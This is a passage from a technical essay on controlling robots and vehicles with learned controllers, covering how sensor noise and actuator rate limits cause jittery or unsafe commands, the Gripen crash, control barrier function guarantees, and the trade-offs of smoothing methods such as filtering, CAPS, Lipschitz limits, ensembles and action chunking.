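The current in an electric motor is roughly proportional to its torque, and the windings heat up with the square of the current. Torque jitter with a standard deviation equal to the average torque therefore doubles the heat and adds no useful work. Wear depends more on how far the parts travel. With independent reading errors of 0.1 m, the lane vehicle's steering would travel about 15 times as far per hour as with exact readings. Mysore and colleagues found that smoother commands also reduced a drone's power use. Damage from heat and wear builds up over hours, so a 40-second simulated run won't show it.

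Vibration can build up quickly when a controller's commands alternate at one of the machine's natural frequencies, where its structure swings most easily. If a part has a damping ratio of 2%, a force that alternates at its natural frequency bends it about 25 times as far as a steady force of the same size, while a single sudden change in force bends it at most about twice as far. A controller that issues ten commands per second and reverses each one produces a 5 Hz oscillation, so it is poorly suited to a vehicle with a mounting that resonates at 5 Hz. Simulators that treat the vehicle as rigid do not reproduce this vibration, but the tester can compare the spectrum of the commands with the natural frequencies of the real machine.

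Tyres also limit a car's total horizontal acceleration, to about 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, and braking and turning share that limit. A car turning at 7 m/s² has √(8² − 7²), or 3.9 m/s², left for braking. It can brake steadily at 3 m/s², but braking that alternates between 1 and 5 m/s² exceeds the available grip half of the time, even though the average is the same. In a gentle turn at 2 m/s², the same alternation would be uncomfortable but safe.

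The lane vehicle's commands are lateral speeds, so a change of 0.31 m/s in one step is a lateral acceleration of 3.1 m/s². With reading errors of 0.1 m, the expert's commands exceed the grip limit of 8 m/s² in about 1% of steps. A gain of 4 raises that to a quarter of steps. On a wet road with half the grip, even the expert exceeds the limit in a fifth of steps. A simulator without a tyre model would carry out commands above the limit that no real car could follow.

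### Commands faster than the actuator

An actuator's rate limit is its maximum speed. Suppose an aircraft's control surface can turn at up to 10° per second, and the command is a sine wave with one cycle per second. The surface can follow a small wave. When the wave is large, the surface is still catching up when the command turns back. It keeps moving in the old direction until it meets the command, and only then reverses. The surface's motion becomes a triangle wave that lags behind the command.

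If R is the rate limit, f the frequency and A the amplitude of the command, the triangle's amplitude is R/(4f), because the surface has a quarter of a cycle to move from the centre to its peak. Once the surface moves at full speed all the time, the lag is

arccos(R/(4fA))

| Amplitude of the command | Rate it requires | Amplitude of the surface's motion | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 6°/s | 1° | none |
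| 5° | 31°/s | 2.5° | 60°, or 0.17 s |
| 10° | 63°/s | 2.5° | 76°, or 0.21 s |

If the corrections in a feedback loop lag too far behind the error, they increase it instead of reducing it. The phase margin is how much additional lag the loop can tolerate before this happens. The flight control system of the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, typically has a phase margin of 45°, according to its engineers Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996). By the formula above, a rate limiter adds 45° of lag when a command requires about 2.2 times the actuator's maximum rate. The limiter also reduces how far the actuator moves, which can steady a system that is stable by itself, but an unstable aircraft needs the full correction.

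#### A small example

Take a version of the lane vehicle that drifts away from the centre by itself:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1u(t)

With the rule u = −3x, this becomes x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), the same as for the expert. Now suppose there is no noise, the lateral speed starts at zero, and the steering can change it by at most 0.1 m/s per step.

| Starting offset | Without the rate limit | With the rate limit |
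|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | returns to the centre | reaches 0.27 m, then returns |
| 0.50 m | returns to the centre | swings to 0.64, −0.63 and 0.44 m before it settles |
| 0.60 m | returns to the centre | reaches 0.83 m, crosses the centre and never comes back |

In the last run, the vehicle reaches the centre still moving right at 1.1 m/s, and the steering takes more than a second to cancel that speed. By then the drift to the right is too strong to stop. The ordinary lane vehicle, which stays where it is when nobody steers, would return from all three starts.

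The difference between recovery and loss here is 10 cm, and a tester who stopped at 0.5 m would have seen the controller recover every time. National Academies Press' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* calls oscillations that start this suddenly "cliff-like". It gives the example of an F-14 fighter whose backup control system cut the maximum rate of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team approached a tanker aircraft in small steps, and the F-14 handled well until it was about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. On contact, it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°. In a later test with a similar outcome, instruments showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds before contact, when he began to aim at the basket itself.

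In a noise sweep, smooth control at one noise level is weak evidence of smooth control at the next if the actuator is close to its limit. The sweep should therefore include the hardest manoeuvres, and the log should record how often the actuator runs at full speed.

#### The Gripen crash

The best-documented case is the crash of a Gripen at an air display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), reconstructs the crash from the flight recorders.

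The pilot came out of a slow left turn and briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings. The aircraft rolled about 20° too far. He corrected to the left and forwards, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate. The aircraft then responded later and later to the stick, so each correction took effect late and required a larger one in the opposite direction. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer also has to move the same surfaces constantly to keep it steady. At one point the pilot's command and the computer's correction added up, and the nose rose so fast that the surfaces couldn't stop it. About 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, the aircraft was out of control. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor.

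SHK concluded that the control system let the pilot issue commands faster than the surfaces could carry them out. It also blamed flaws in the control system for the loss of another Gripen in 1989. No outside disturbance played a part in the 1993 crash, so it is a case of rate limiting, not sensor noise. But an actuator's rate limit applies whatever the cause of a large command, so a learned controller with a high gain and a noisy sensor can reach that limit in the same way.

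Before the crash, the developers knew that a pilot could make the aircraft stall, but they assumed that no pilot would steer that way. In earlier simulator tests by the manufacturer, Saab, pilots could barely keep control once the four wing surfaces spent, on average, more than about 2% of the time at their rate limit. The pilots also moved the stick less in the simulator than in real landings, so the problem looked smaller in the simulator than it was. The aircraft had a warning for rate limiting, but the designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, so it appeared when the aircraft could no longer be saved.

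Gentler stick movements would probably have prevented the accident, according to Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash*. Flight International reported that Saab's new software had 11 filters that limited stick commands when the control surfaces approached their maximum rate, and removed the delay when the pilot reversed the stick. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* points out that large aeroplanes can't carry generously oversized actuators, and recommends software that corrects the lag.

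### What a control barrier function guarantees

The optimisation layer at the end of some learned controllers can guarantee safety, though the guarantee seems to require smooth control.

Such a layer permits only commands that keep the safety margin b(x) from shrinking faster than a fixed rate c times the margin itself:

db/dt ≥ −c·b

If every safe state has at least one command that satisfies this condition, b is a control barrier function. The system may approach the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer. For the lane vehicle and its wall at x = 1, the margin b = 1 − x shrinks at the commanded speed u, so the condition is u ≤ c(1 − x). With c = 5 per second, this is the constraint that made the optimisation layer's gain jump in the earlier example.

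*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual theorem, with a more general function in place of c·b. If a locally Lipschitz continuous controller satisfies the condition at every safe state, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. "Locally Lipschitz" means the command's slope is limited near each state, which rules out jumps. Xiao and colleagues also state the theorem for Lipschitz continuous controllers.

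It is tempting to conclude that jumpy commands void the guarantee. But the proof that the margin stays positive does not need continuity. Multiply b by eᶜᵗ and take the derivative:

d(b·eᶜᵗ)/dt = (db/dt + c·b)·eᶜᵗ ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so b(t) is at least b(0)·e⁻ᶜᵗ, which is positive. If the command jumps, db/dt jumps with it, but b stays continuous, and the argument still holds before and after the jump.

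In the theorem, Lipschitz continuity also ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution, at least for some time. A rule that always steers at 1 m/s towards the centre has no proper solution at the centre in continuous time, because the direction would have to reverse infinitely often. A digital controller avoids this by holding each command until the next step. *Differentiable Predictive Control with Safety Guarantees* (Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues, 2022) proves safety for such commands, which stay constant during each step and jump at the end. The proof requires the condition only at "almost every" moment, so isolated jumps do not invalidate it.

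For example, the lane vehicle could start 0.2 m from the wall and alternate at every step between moving towards it and away from it at 1 m/s. The command would change by 2 m/s at every step, but the vehicle would never touch the wall because its margin would only alternate between 0.2 and 0.1 m.

### A condition checked at the wrong state

Noise breaks the guarantee in a different way. The layer computes the permitted command from the reading, but the command moves the real vehicle.

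Suppose the true margin is 0.2 m and the sensor reports 0.5 m. With c = 5, the layer permits 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m/s towards the wall. If the network commands that speed, the vehicle moves 0.25 m in the next 0.1 s and ends up with a margin of −0.05 m, even though it satisfied every rule according to the sensor reading.

If the tester knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, the layer can subtract this bound from the measured margin before it applies the condition. These are the results when the vehicle always takes the fastest permitted approach:

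| True margin (m) | Measured margin (m) | Bound subtracted (m) | Permitted speed towards the wall (m/s) | True margin after 0.1 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 0.40 |

The third row shows the protection. The last two rows show the drawback, which is that the layer now pushes the vehicle away from the wall when the reading is correct or already too low.

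The same example shows that equally jittery controllers can differ greatly in safety. In this version, the reading has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, there are no random pushes, and the network always outputs a speed above the limit, so the layer alone sets the command. Without the subtraction, the vehicle settles around a margin of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.058 m, and is inside the wall half of the time. With 0.3 m subtracted, it settles around a margin of 0.3 m with the same standard deviation, and the chance of being inside the wall at any given step is about one in ten million. The typical step-to-step change in the command is 0.91 m/s in both cases, and the two controllers cannot be distinguished by any measure of smoothness.

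A constant error is even worse. If the sensor always overstates the margin by 0.3 m, the vehicle moves smoothly to a point 0.3 m beyond the wall. Lowering c makes the approach slower but doesn't change where it ends.

#### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Dean and colleagues turned this subtraction into a general method. Let ε be a bound on the error in the estimated state. Their condition requires the estimated margin to satisfy the usual inequality with an amount to spare:

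a + d·|u|

Both a and d are proportional to ε. The first part covers errors in the margin and in how the system moves by itself. The second covers errors in what the command will do and grows with the size of the command.

For the lane vehicle, a command has the same effect everywhere, so d is zero and a is 5ε. The condition becomes u ≤ 5(b − ε), which is the subtraction in the table. In other systems d matters. If a robot's heading estimate may be off by 0.1 radians, driving at 1 m/s can carry it sideways at 0.1 m/s, and driving at 10 m/s can carry it sideways at 1 m/s. Larger commands therefore need a larger reserve when the state is uncertain. This is an argument against large commands, but not against non-smooth ones.

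Dean and colleagues assume that the same state always gives the same reading, so their theorem as stated does not cover random sensor noise. They also leave open whether their optimisation layer is Lipschitz continuous, which the theorem requires. They note that developers often add a slack variable, which lets the layer break the condition, with a penalty, when no command satisfies it. The software keeps running, but the proof does not cover those moments.

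Someone also has to supply ε. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) derives it for a learned perception network from the network's training data. The error at a new state is at most the error at a nearby training point plus a slope S times the distance between them. If the network was off by 0.05 m at the training point, S is 0.2, and the car is 0.5 m away, the bound is 0.15 m. The paper estimates S by sampling many states around each training point. The bound holds only within a set radius of the training data, so the controller also has to keep the car within that radius.

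Gaussian noise is unbounded. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, an error exceeds 0.3 m in the dangerous direction about once in 740 readings, so the chance of at least one such error over 400 steps is 42%. Most of these errors would do no harm, because they matter only when the vehicle is very close to the wall, but safety can now be guaranteed only with some probability.

#### Between the samples

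A controller that checks its condition ten times per second can violate that condition between checks. If the lane vehicle starts a step of length h with margin b and moves at the permitted speed c·b throughout, its margin at the end is b(1 − c·h). With c = 5 and steps of 0.1 s, the margin halves at each step and stays positive. With steps of 0.3 s, it becomes −0.5b, and the vehicle hits the wall 0.2 s into the step even though its reading was perfect.

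Shaw Cortez and colleagues prevent this with an extra reserve that grows with the length of the step. For a lane vehicle with a top speed of 1 m/s and steps of 0.1 s, their condition becomes u ≤ 5(b − 0.1), again without random pushes. The 0.1 m is the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check. By the simple calculation above, this vehicle didn't need the reserve, so the general formula is stricter than necessary here.

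They also apply the condition only in a band next to the boundary, wide enough that no vehicle can cross it between two checks. Outside the band, the network's commands are unrestricted. Suppose the band is 0.15 m wide and the network outputs 1 m/s towards the wall. At a margin of 0.16 m the command is 1 m/s, and at 0.15 m it drops to 0.25 m/s. Sensor noise near the edge of the band could make the command switch repeatedly between these speeds. With exact readings, the controller is provably safe despite the jump in its command.

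The tester's log can also miss a collision that happens between steps. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 m per step. If it drives straight through an obstacle 1 m wide, the log may record it 1 m before the obstacle's centre and then 1 m past it, with a margin of 0.5 m both times. The simulator should therefore compute the smallest margin along the path between steps.

#### What the caution costs

Each reserve makes the controller more conservative. For a vehicle treated as a point in a corridor with walls on both sides, subtracting 0.3 m from each margin leaves no permitted command if the corridor is less than 0.6 m wide, even though a vehicle with exact readings could drive through.

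*Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025), a doctoral thesis on barrier functions, confirms that this is a general problem. The usual methods can lead to false confidence because they assume perfect knowledge of the state, which is rare in practice. Robust methods keep their guarantee under bounded errors but are often so conservative that performance suffers. Cosner's alternatives include learning how much robustness is needed, which may give up the formal guarantee, and limiting the probability of a violation when the disturbances have no bound. The last option seems the most natural for noisy sensors, provided the tester has measured the noise well.

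### When abrupt control is right

A car is driving at 20 m/s when an obstacle appears 34 m ahead. Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 25 m. If the developer has smoothed the controller so that braking can increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, the car takes 1.6 s to reach full braking and needs 40 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, even though the controller scores very well on smoothness.

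A barrier function would require the abrupt response here. The command is now an acceleration, which does not directly change the distance to the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues handle such cases by applying the condition repeatedly until the command appears in it. With c = 1 per second, speed v and distance b, the car must brake at a rate of at least 2v − b. When the obstacle appears, the required braking jumps from zero to 6 m/s², then rises to nearly 8 m/s² over the next 0.6 s. Smoothing this command would violate the condition that keeps the car safe.

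A smooth controller can still be unsafe. A lane controller that never steers, for example, has no jitter but drifts into the wall. SHK similarly notes that any limiter that stops a Gripen pilot from exceeding safe limits also reduces performance.

A software rate limit can therefore either prevent a crash or cause one, depending on whether the actuator could have carried out the command and whether the situation required it. The tester can check whether the situation required the command by comparing the run with its noise-free baseline. Braking for a real obstacle appears in both runs, but jitter from sensor noise appears only in the noisy one.

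### Telling a hazard from a harmless tremor

Jitter is a hazard when the commands exceed what the actuator or the tyres can deliver, or when they excite a natural frequency. Comparing requested and executed commands shows where the actuator falls short. Saab's figure of 2% of the time at the rate limit is a cautionary reference, but it comes from an unstable aircraft with a human pilot and is not a general threshold. With reading errors of 0.1 m, an actuator limited to 1 m/s² would fail to follow about three quarters of the changes requested by the lane vehicle's expert. The lane vehicle would tolerate this because it does not drift away by itself, but an unstable vehicle might not.

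In other cases jitter is a warning sign, because its size indicates how large the errors in the readings are. At a gain of 2, independent errors cause a typical step change of about 3.12 (1.56 × 2) times their standard deviation. A tester who measures changes of 0.31 m/s can therefore infer errors of about 0.1 m and check whether the safety layer has subtracted enough. For a network, the tester would first need to know its gain at the states in question. This method can't detect a constant offset in the readings.

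Jitter is sometimes harmless. In the middle of its lane, with a strong actuator on a dry road, the expert with reading errors of 0.1 m typically strays 0.037 m, and the wall is 1 m away. Smoothing its commands would make the ride more comfortable and the steering last longer but hardly make the vehicle safer.

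## How control outputs are made steadier, and what that costs

Developers can steady a controller's commands by filtering its readings or its output, penalising changes during training, limiting the network's gain, averaging several controllers, or letting the controller plan several commands at a time. They can also train it on noisy inputs, though Malili found mixed results. Most of these methods make the controller respond more weakly or later to all its readings, including those that show a real obstacle.

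### Filtering

The simplest filter replaces the latest reading with the average of the last m readings. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/m that of a single reading, so averaging nine readings cuts the standard deviation to a third. With readings 0.1 s apart, the oldest of the nine is 0.8 s old, so the average describes where the vehicle was 0.4 s ago.

That delay limits the gain the controller can use. Without a filter, the lane vehicle becomes unstable at a gain of 20. With an average of m readings, it starts to swing with a period of 2m steps at a gain of

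K = 20m·sin²(90°/m)

For m = 9 this limit is about 5.4 per second, and at that gain the system swings once every 1.8 s. A gain of 10, which is best when the readings are exact, is therefore unstable with this filter.

The expert's gain of 2 remains stable with the filter, but filtering still has a drawback. In this table, the reading errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the vehicle also receives its usual random pushes. The last column shows how long the vehicle takes to undo half of a sudden sideways displacement.

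| Controller | Typical step change (m/s) | Typical offset (m) | Time to halve a displacement (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 2, no filter | 0.31 | 0.037 | 0.4 |
| Gain 2, average of nine readings | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.7 |
| Gain 0.25, no filter | 0.04 | 0.046 | 2.8 |
| Gain 2, Kalman filter | 0.02 | 0.035 | 1.2 |

Averaging makes the commands about eight times smoother, but the vehicle strays further from the centre. Cutting the gain to 0.25 gives almost the same jitter and offset without any filter, but the vehicle recovers very slowly. The averaged controller recovers faster, but after a displacement of 0.5 m it swings 0.14 m past the centre, which the unfiltered expert never does.

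A Kalman filter avoids most of this delay by using the commands as well as the readings. At each step it predicts the vehicle's new position from the last command, then moves that estimate a fraction of the way towards the new reading. The best fraction at these noise levels is about a tenth. The filter does best on both jitter and offset here because it has an exact model of the vehicle, and it does worse when the model is wrong. In a steady crosswind of 0.01 m per step, which the model doesn't include, the vehicle settles 0.145 m off centre instead of 0.05 m.

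None of the four controllers can remove a constant sensor offset. If every reading is wrong by 0.05 m, so is the average of nine. Averaging nine readings also leaves 87% of the standard deviation of errors that last about a second, like the autoregressive noise used earlier.

#### Adding a filter to a trained network

Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on the output of a trained network in their one-dimensional task. A median filter and an exponential moving average caused minor overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, the same type as the nine-reading average, caused a complete loss of control. The researchers suspect that the network had overfitted to the unfiltered system and overcompensated when the response changed.

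The delay alone may explain it. The ideal controller in that task removes the whole error in one step, like a lane controller with a gain of 10. By the formula above, averaging over five or more steps would destabilise even that controller. They had tuned the filters on a conventional controller, which may have had a lower gain.

Training the network with the filter in place is difficult because the system's next state then depends on earlier commands as well as the current one, so the network also needs those earlier commands as input. Mysore and colleagues report that training could fail completely without this history, and that adding it let them succeed on simple tasks but not on their drone.

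If the controller has a safety layer, the filter should come before it, because a filter placed after it can raise the speed above the layer's limit. Suppose the network always commands 1 m/s towards the wall, the readings are exact, and the layer limits the speed to 5 times the margin. At a margin of 0.2 m the command is still 1 m/s, and at 0.1 m the layer lowers it to 0.5 m/s. A nine-step average after the layer combines this with eight earlier commands of 1 m/s and sends 0.94 m/s. The margin shrinks to 0.006 m, and one step later the vehicle is inside the wall.

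#### The delay test

Filters reduce the amount of delay a controller can tolerate. To measure this, the tester delays every reading by a few more steps at a time until the controller becomes unstable. The expert tolerates an extra 0.7 s without a filter, but only 0.4 s with the nine-reading average. A slow camera or a busy computer could add enough delay to exceed that limit.

Filters also slow the response to emergencies. Braking from 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop. If a filter averages the last nine braking commands, issued at ten per second, the car needs about 33 m. With the obstacle 34 m away, it would just stop in time.

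### Penalising changes during training

A training penalty leaves no filter in the running controller. Mysore and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2020 as CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). Training then maximises

J − λ_T‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

J is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, sₜ is the state at step t, and s̄ₜ is a random state close to sₜ. The temporal term, with weight λ_T, penalises the difference between consecutive commands. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, penalises the difference between the commands for sₜ and s̄ₜ. The designer sets the spread of s̄ₜ around sₜ according to the expected sensor noise.

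For a lane controller u = −Kx, the spatial term is K times the distance between the two states, so it penalises the gain. The earlier reward of −x² led to a gain of 10. If the designer subtracts 0.003 times the square of the spatial term from this reward, and the nearby states are a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 m apart, the best gain falls to about 2.

The temporal term in CAPS also penalises necessary changes. When the expert returns from an offset of 0.5 m, its command correctly changes by 0.2 m/s and then by 0.16 m/s, and the term penalises both changes.

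#### The quadrotor test

Mysore and colleagues flew CAPS on a four-rotor drone. The controller had to follow the rotation rates a pilot requested. They compared it with a conventional controller and the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier neural flight controller whose designers had shaped its reward heavily to get smooth commands.

| Controller | Average current (A) | Tracking error (deg/s) |
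|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 5.19 |
| Temporal term only | 7.59 | 7.82 |
| Spatial term only | 4.59 | 14.85 |
| CAPS, both terms | 4.86 | 9.28 |

CAPS's often-quoted reduction of almost 80% in power use is relative to Neuroflight. The conventional controller already used 65% less power than Neuroflight and followed the pilot's commands more accurately than any CAPS agent. CAPS drew 40% less current than the conventional controller, but its tracking error was nearly twice as large. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for real flight.

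All ten CAPS agents were safe to fly, whereas only a handful of the Neuroflight agents were. The CAPS agents also had a simpler reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The result is six years old, and later methods are mostly designed to reduce the loss of accuracy.

#### Penalising zigzags instead of changes

*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes Grad-CAPS, which penalises the difference between successive changes in the control output. The expert's first four commands on its way back from 0.5 m change by 0.16 m/s per step on average. CAPS gives the same temporal penalty to a controller that zigzags by 0.16 m/s per step. The difference between successive changes is about 0.04 m/s for the expert and 0.33 m/s for the zigzag, so Grad-CAPS penalises the zigzag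 more.

A policy can still lower this penalty by making all its changes small. Grad-CAPS therefore scales the second difference by a factor of roughly tanh(1/|δ|), where δ is the net change over two steps. This scaling seems to do little in practice, because for a single command between −1 and 1, |δ| can't exceed 2, so the factor stays between 0.46 and 1.

CAPS tracked worst in a test where the policy had to predict the next point of a wave. On a square wave, its average reward was −18.6, compared with −14.3 for both Grad-CAPS and a policy without a penalty. The average change in command was between 0.14 and 0.15 for all three, so a smoothness score alone wouldn't have shown that CAPS had blurred the jumps. On a cosine wave, CAPS had the smoothest output but the lowest reward, at −20.7, compared with −16.6 without a penalty and −14.2 for Grad-CAPS.

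#### Penalising surprises

ASAP, which Kwak and Hwang published in January 2026, changes the spatial term. It trains a predictor to predict the policy's next command from the previous state, and the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual commands. When the lane vehicle moves from 0.5 m to 0.4 m, the predictor can predict that the expert's command will go from −1 to −0.8 m/s, so the penalty is almost zero. A command that reacts to a random push is penalized. ASAP also includes a version of the Grad-CAPS term.

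Across six simulated tasks with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, ASAP improved the Fourier smoothness score by 43% on average. It had the best smoothness on five tasks and the highest return on three. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691 with ASAP and to 2,362 with CAPS. Kwak and Hwang attribute ASAP's drop to too much smoothing where the robot has to change its commands quickly. The standard deviations were 900 to 1,000, so these differences in return are weak evidence.

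ASAP reduced a simulated robot arm's average error in reaching its targets from 0.90 cm to 0.62 cm. But on a cube-lifting task, the spread of the returns doubled. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the penalty restricted exploration, so some training runs never learned the task properly. They also warn that heavy noise may weaken the method, because very different states then count as similar.

Papers use different formulas for "Grad-CAPS". Kwak and Hwang divide the second difference by tanh(δ) plus a small constant, which makes the penalty very large for a pure zigzag, while Jiang and colleagues omit the scaling.

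#### What the penalty costs on a humanoid robot

The July 2026 humanoid study by Jiang and colleagues shows the trade-off on a larger scale. They removed the baseline's reward penalties on rough commands, along with its penalties on effort, such as large torques. Success on ordinary held-out movements rose from 98.2% to 99.5%, and the failure rate on fast training movements such as running and jumping fell from 3.6% to 1.3%. But the squared step change nearly tripled, as the earlier table showed, and Jiang and colleagues consider the resulting policy unfit for a real robot. Because they removed both kinds of penalty together, the baseline's extra failures can't be attributed to the rough-command penalties alone.

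Moving the smoothness penalty from the reward into a separate training loss kept part of the gain. On the hardest held-out movements, the average position error was 66.6 mm for CAPS, 69.2 mm for Grad-CAPS and 70.4 mm for the baseline. Grad-CAPS was smoother. The comparison used only one strength for each loss, so it doesn't show that either method is better in general. The final controller, after more training without a smoothness penalty in the reward, had a squared step change of 1.03, nearly twice the baseline's 0.54. The paper gives no systematic measurements from a real robot.

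To check any of these penalties, testers should make an obstacle appear suddenly, measure the time from its appearance to full braking, and compare that with the time for the same policy trained without the penalty. A sudden obstacle can't be predicted from the previous state, so ASAP penalises the right response to it in the same way as a response to noise. If such events are rare in training, a slow response barely lowers the average return.

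### Limiting the network's gain

Penalties discourage a high gain but don't rule it out. A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit can't exceed it for any input.

A network's gain is at most the product of its layers' gains. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits each hidden layer's gain to 1 and scales the whole network so that its gain is at most a chosen value γ. One way to limit a layer's gain is spectral normalisation, which divides the layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input.

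The product of the layers' gains can be far above the network's true gain. Suppose one layer passes its first input unchanged and shrinks its second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a gain of 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink both inputs to a tenth. The network is therefore ten times less responsive than its limit allows. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses networks with an exact, preset Lipschitz constant for this reason.

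A single gain limit for all situations can also make the controller respond too weakly. Suppose one input switches from 0 to 1 when an obstacle appears, and the car should respond by braking at 8 m/s². That requires a gain of 8 for this input. A limit of 2 allows at most 2 m/s² of extra braking, so the car would need 100 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 25 m. Some systems also need a minimum gain. The lane vehicle that drifts away by itself, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1u(t), needs a gain above 1. Below that, no controller, smooth or not, can bring it back to the centre.

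LipsNet, from 2023, therefore adapts its limit to the state. Kwak and Hwang tested it on two walking tasks with SAC, another common algorithm:

| Policy | Hopper: return, smoothness score | Walker: return, smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3,349, 0.856 | 4,476, 0.823 |
| SAC with LipsNet | 2,798, 0.838 | 3,942, 0.915 |
| SAC with ASAP | 3,448, 0.498 | 4,665, 0.578 |
| SAC with LipsNet and ASAP | 3,105, 0.381 | 4,475, 0.485 |

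Lower smoothness scores are better. LipsNet alone hardly changed the score on Hopper, made it worse on Walker, and lowered returns on both. But this comparison comes from a competing method's paper, and the tasks seem to have used noise-free readings, so it is weak evidence of how robust LipsNet is to noise.

Its 2025 successor, LipsNet++, has a separate part for each of the two causes of rough commands that Song and colleagues identified. A trainable filter layer strengthens some frequencies in the observations and weakens others, and a penalty on the network's Jacobian lowers the network's gain. They report state-of-the-art robustness and smoothness in simulation and on a small real vehicle. The filter is trained together with the policy, which could avoid the mismatch that Mysore and colleagues saw with added filters. Filtering by frequency still can't separate a constant sensor offset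 from a real one, because a vehicle that is actually off centre produces the same constant reading.

A controller whose gain limit is too low may look smooth in ordinary driving, so a sudden obstacle is the best check here too. The tester should also include the hardest manoeuvre the vehicle must perform.

### Averaging several controllers

Another approach trains several networks and sends the average of their commands. ABNet, for example, combines the outputs of several controllers.

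Let h controllers each have a command error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is

(1/h²)[hσ² + h(h − 1)rσ²] = σ²[r + (1 − r)/h]

The first term in the left-hand bracket adds up the h separate variances, and the second adds the covariances of the h(h − 1) ordered pairs. The share of the variance that remains is therefore r + (1 − r)/h:

| Correlation r | 2 controllers | 10 controllers | 100 controllers |
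|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 80.2% |

With independent errors, more controllers always help. Otherwise the variance can't fall below r times its original value.

Controllers that share one noisy sensor have correlated errors. Suppose ten networks have all learned the expert's rule, each with an additional error of its own:

uᵢ = −2(x + n) + eᵢ

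Let the sensor noise n have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and each eᵢ an independent standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The noise contributes a variance of 0.04 to every command and eᵢ contributes 0.01, so r = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Averaging ten networks reduces the variance from the eᵢ to 0.001 but leaves the variance from the noise unchanged. The standard deviation of the command therefore falls only about 9%, from 0.224 to 0.202 m/s, and even infinitely many networks couldn't bring it below 0.2 m/s. Averaging ten sensors with independent errors and using a single network without the error eᵢ would bring it to about 0.063 m/s.

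Giving the networks different gains doesn't help either. The average of controllers with gains of 1, 2 and 3 responds to the reading exactly like one controller with a gain of 2. Averaging can still remove bends that differ between networks, such as the small ripples that made one controller's gain swing between 5 and 15. It also reduces the variation caused by each policy's random choices.

A tester can quickly check whether the controllers share a weakness by adding a constant offset to their common reading. If the offset is 0.05 m, all ten steer to the same wrong position, and their close agreement could easily be mistaken for confidence. The formula also doesn't measure whether the average command is a good one. If half of the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, all at 1 m/s, the average drives straight into it. An obstacle in the middle of the lane, with equal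 room on both sides, is a good test for this.

### Executing short planned sequences

With action chunking, the controller takes one reading, plans several commands and carries them out before it uses another reading. Suppose the lane vehicle's controller plans eight commands at a time, using the commands the expert would give if the first reading were exact and no pushes followed. With reading errors of 0.1 m, the typical step change falls from 0.31 to 0.11 m/s.

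Commands change gently within each sequence, but most of the roughness moves to the boundaries between sequences, where the command typically jumps by 0.29 m/s. The vehicle's typical offset also rises from 0.037 m to about 0.08 m. One bad reading now affects the commands for 0.8 s, long enough for the vehicle to follow 83% of the error.

#### Why chunking can still help

Zhang and colleagues show that chunking can stop a learned controller's own errors from compounding. If the system is stable when left alone and the action sequences are long enough, the closed-loop error stays within a fixed multiple of the open-loop error. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Developers don't use chunking mainly to suppress sensor noise.

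The benefit comes from executing several commands without taking new readings in between. A controller that plans eight commands but executes only the first before replanning gets no such guarantee. On a difficult simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer sequences sharply raised the success rate, even though the policy could observe the full state.

They also warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet". Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast conventional controller moves the arm to each commanded position. The lane vehicle doesn't meet it, because a displaced vehicle stays where it is. Chunking is much riskier for the version that drifts away by itself. With a matching eight-step plan, an error of 0.1 m in the first reading puts that vehicle about 0.2 m off course by the end.

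#### Faster commands and rougher joins

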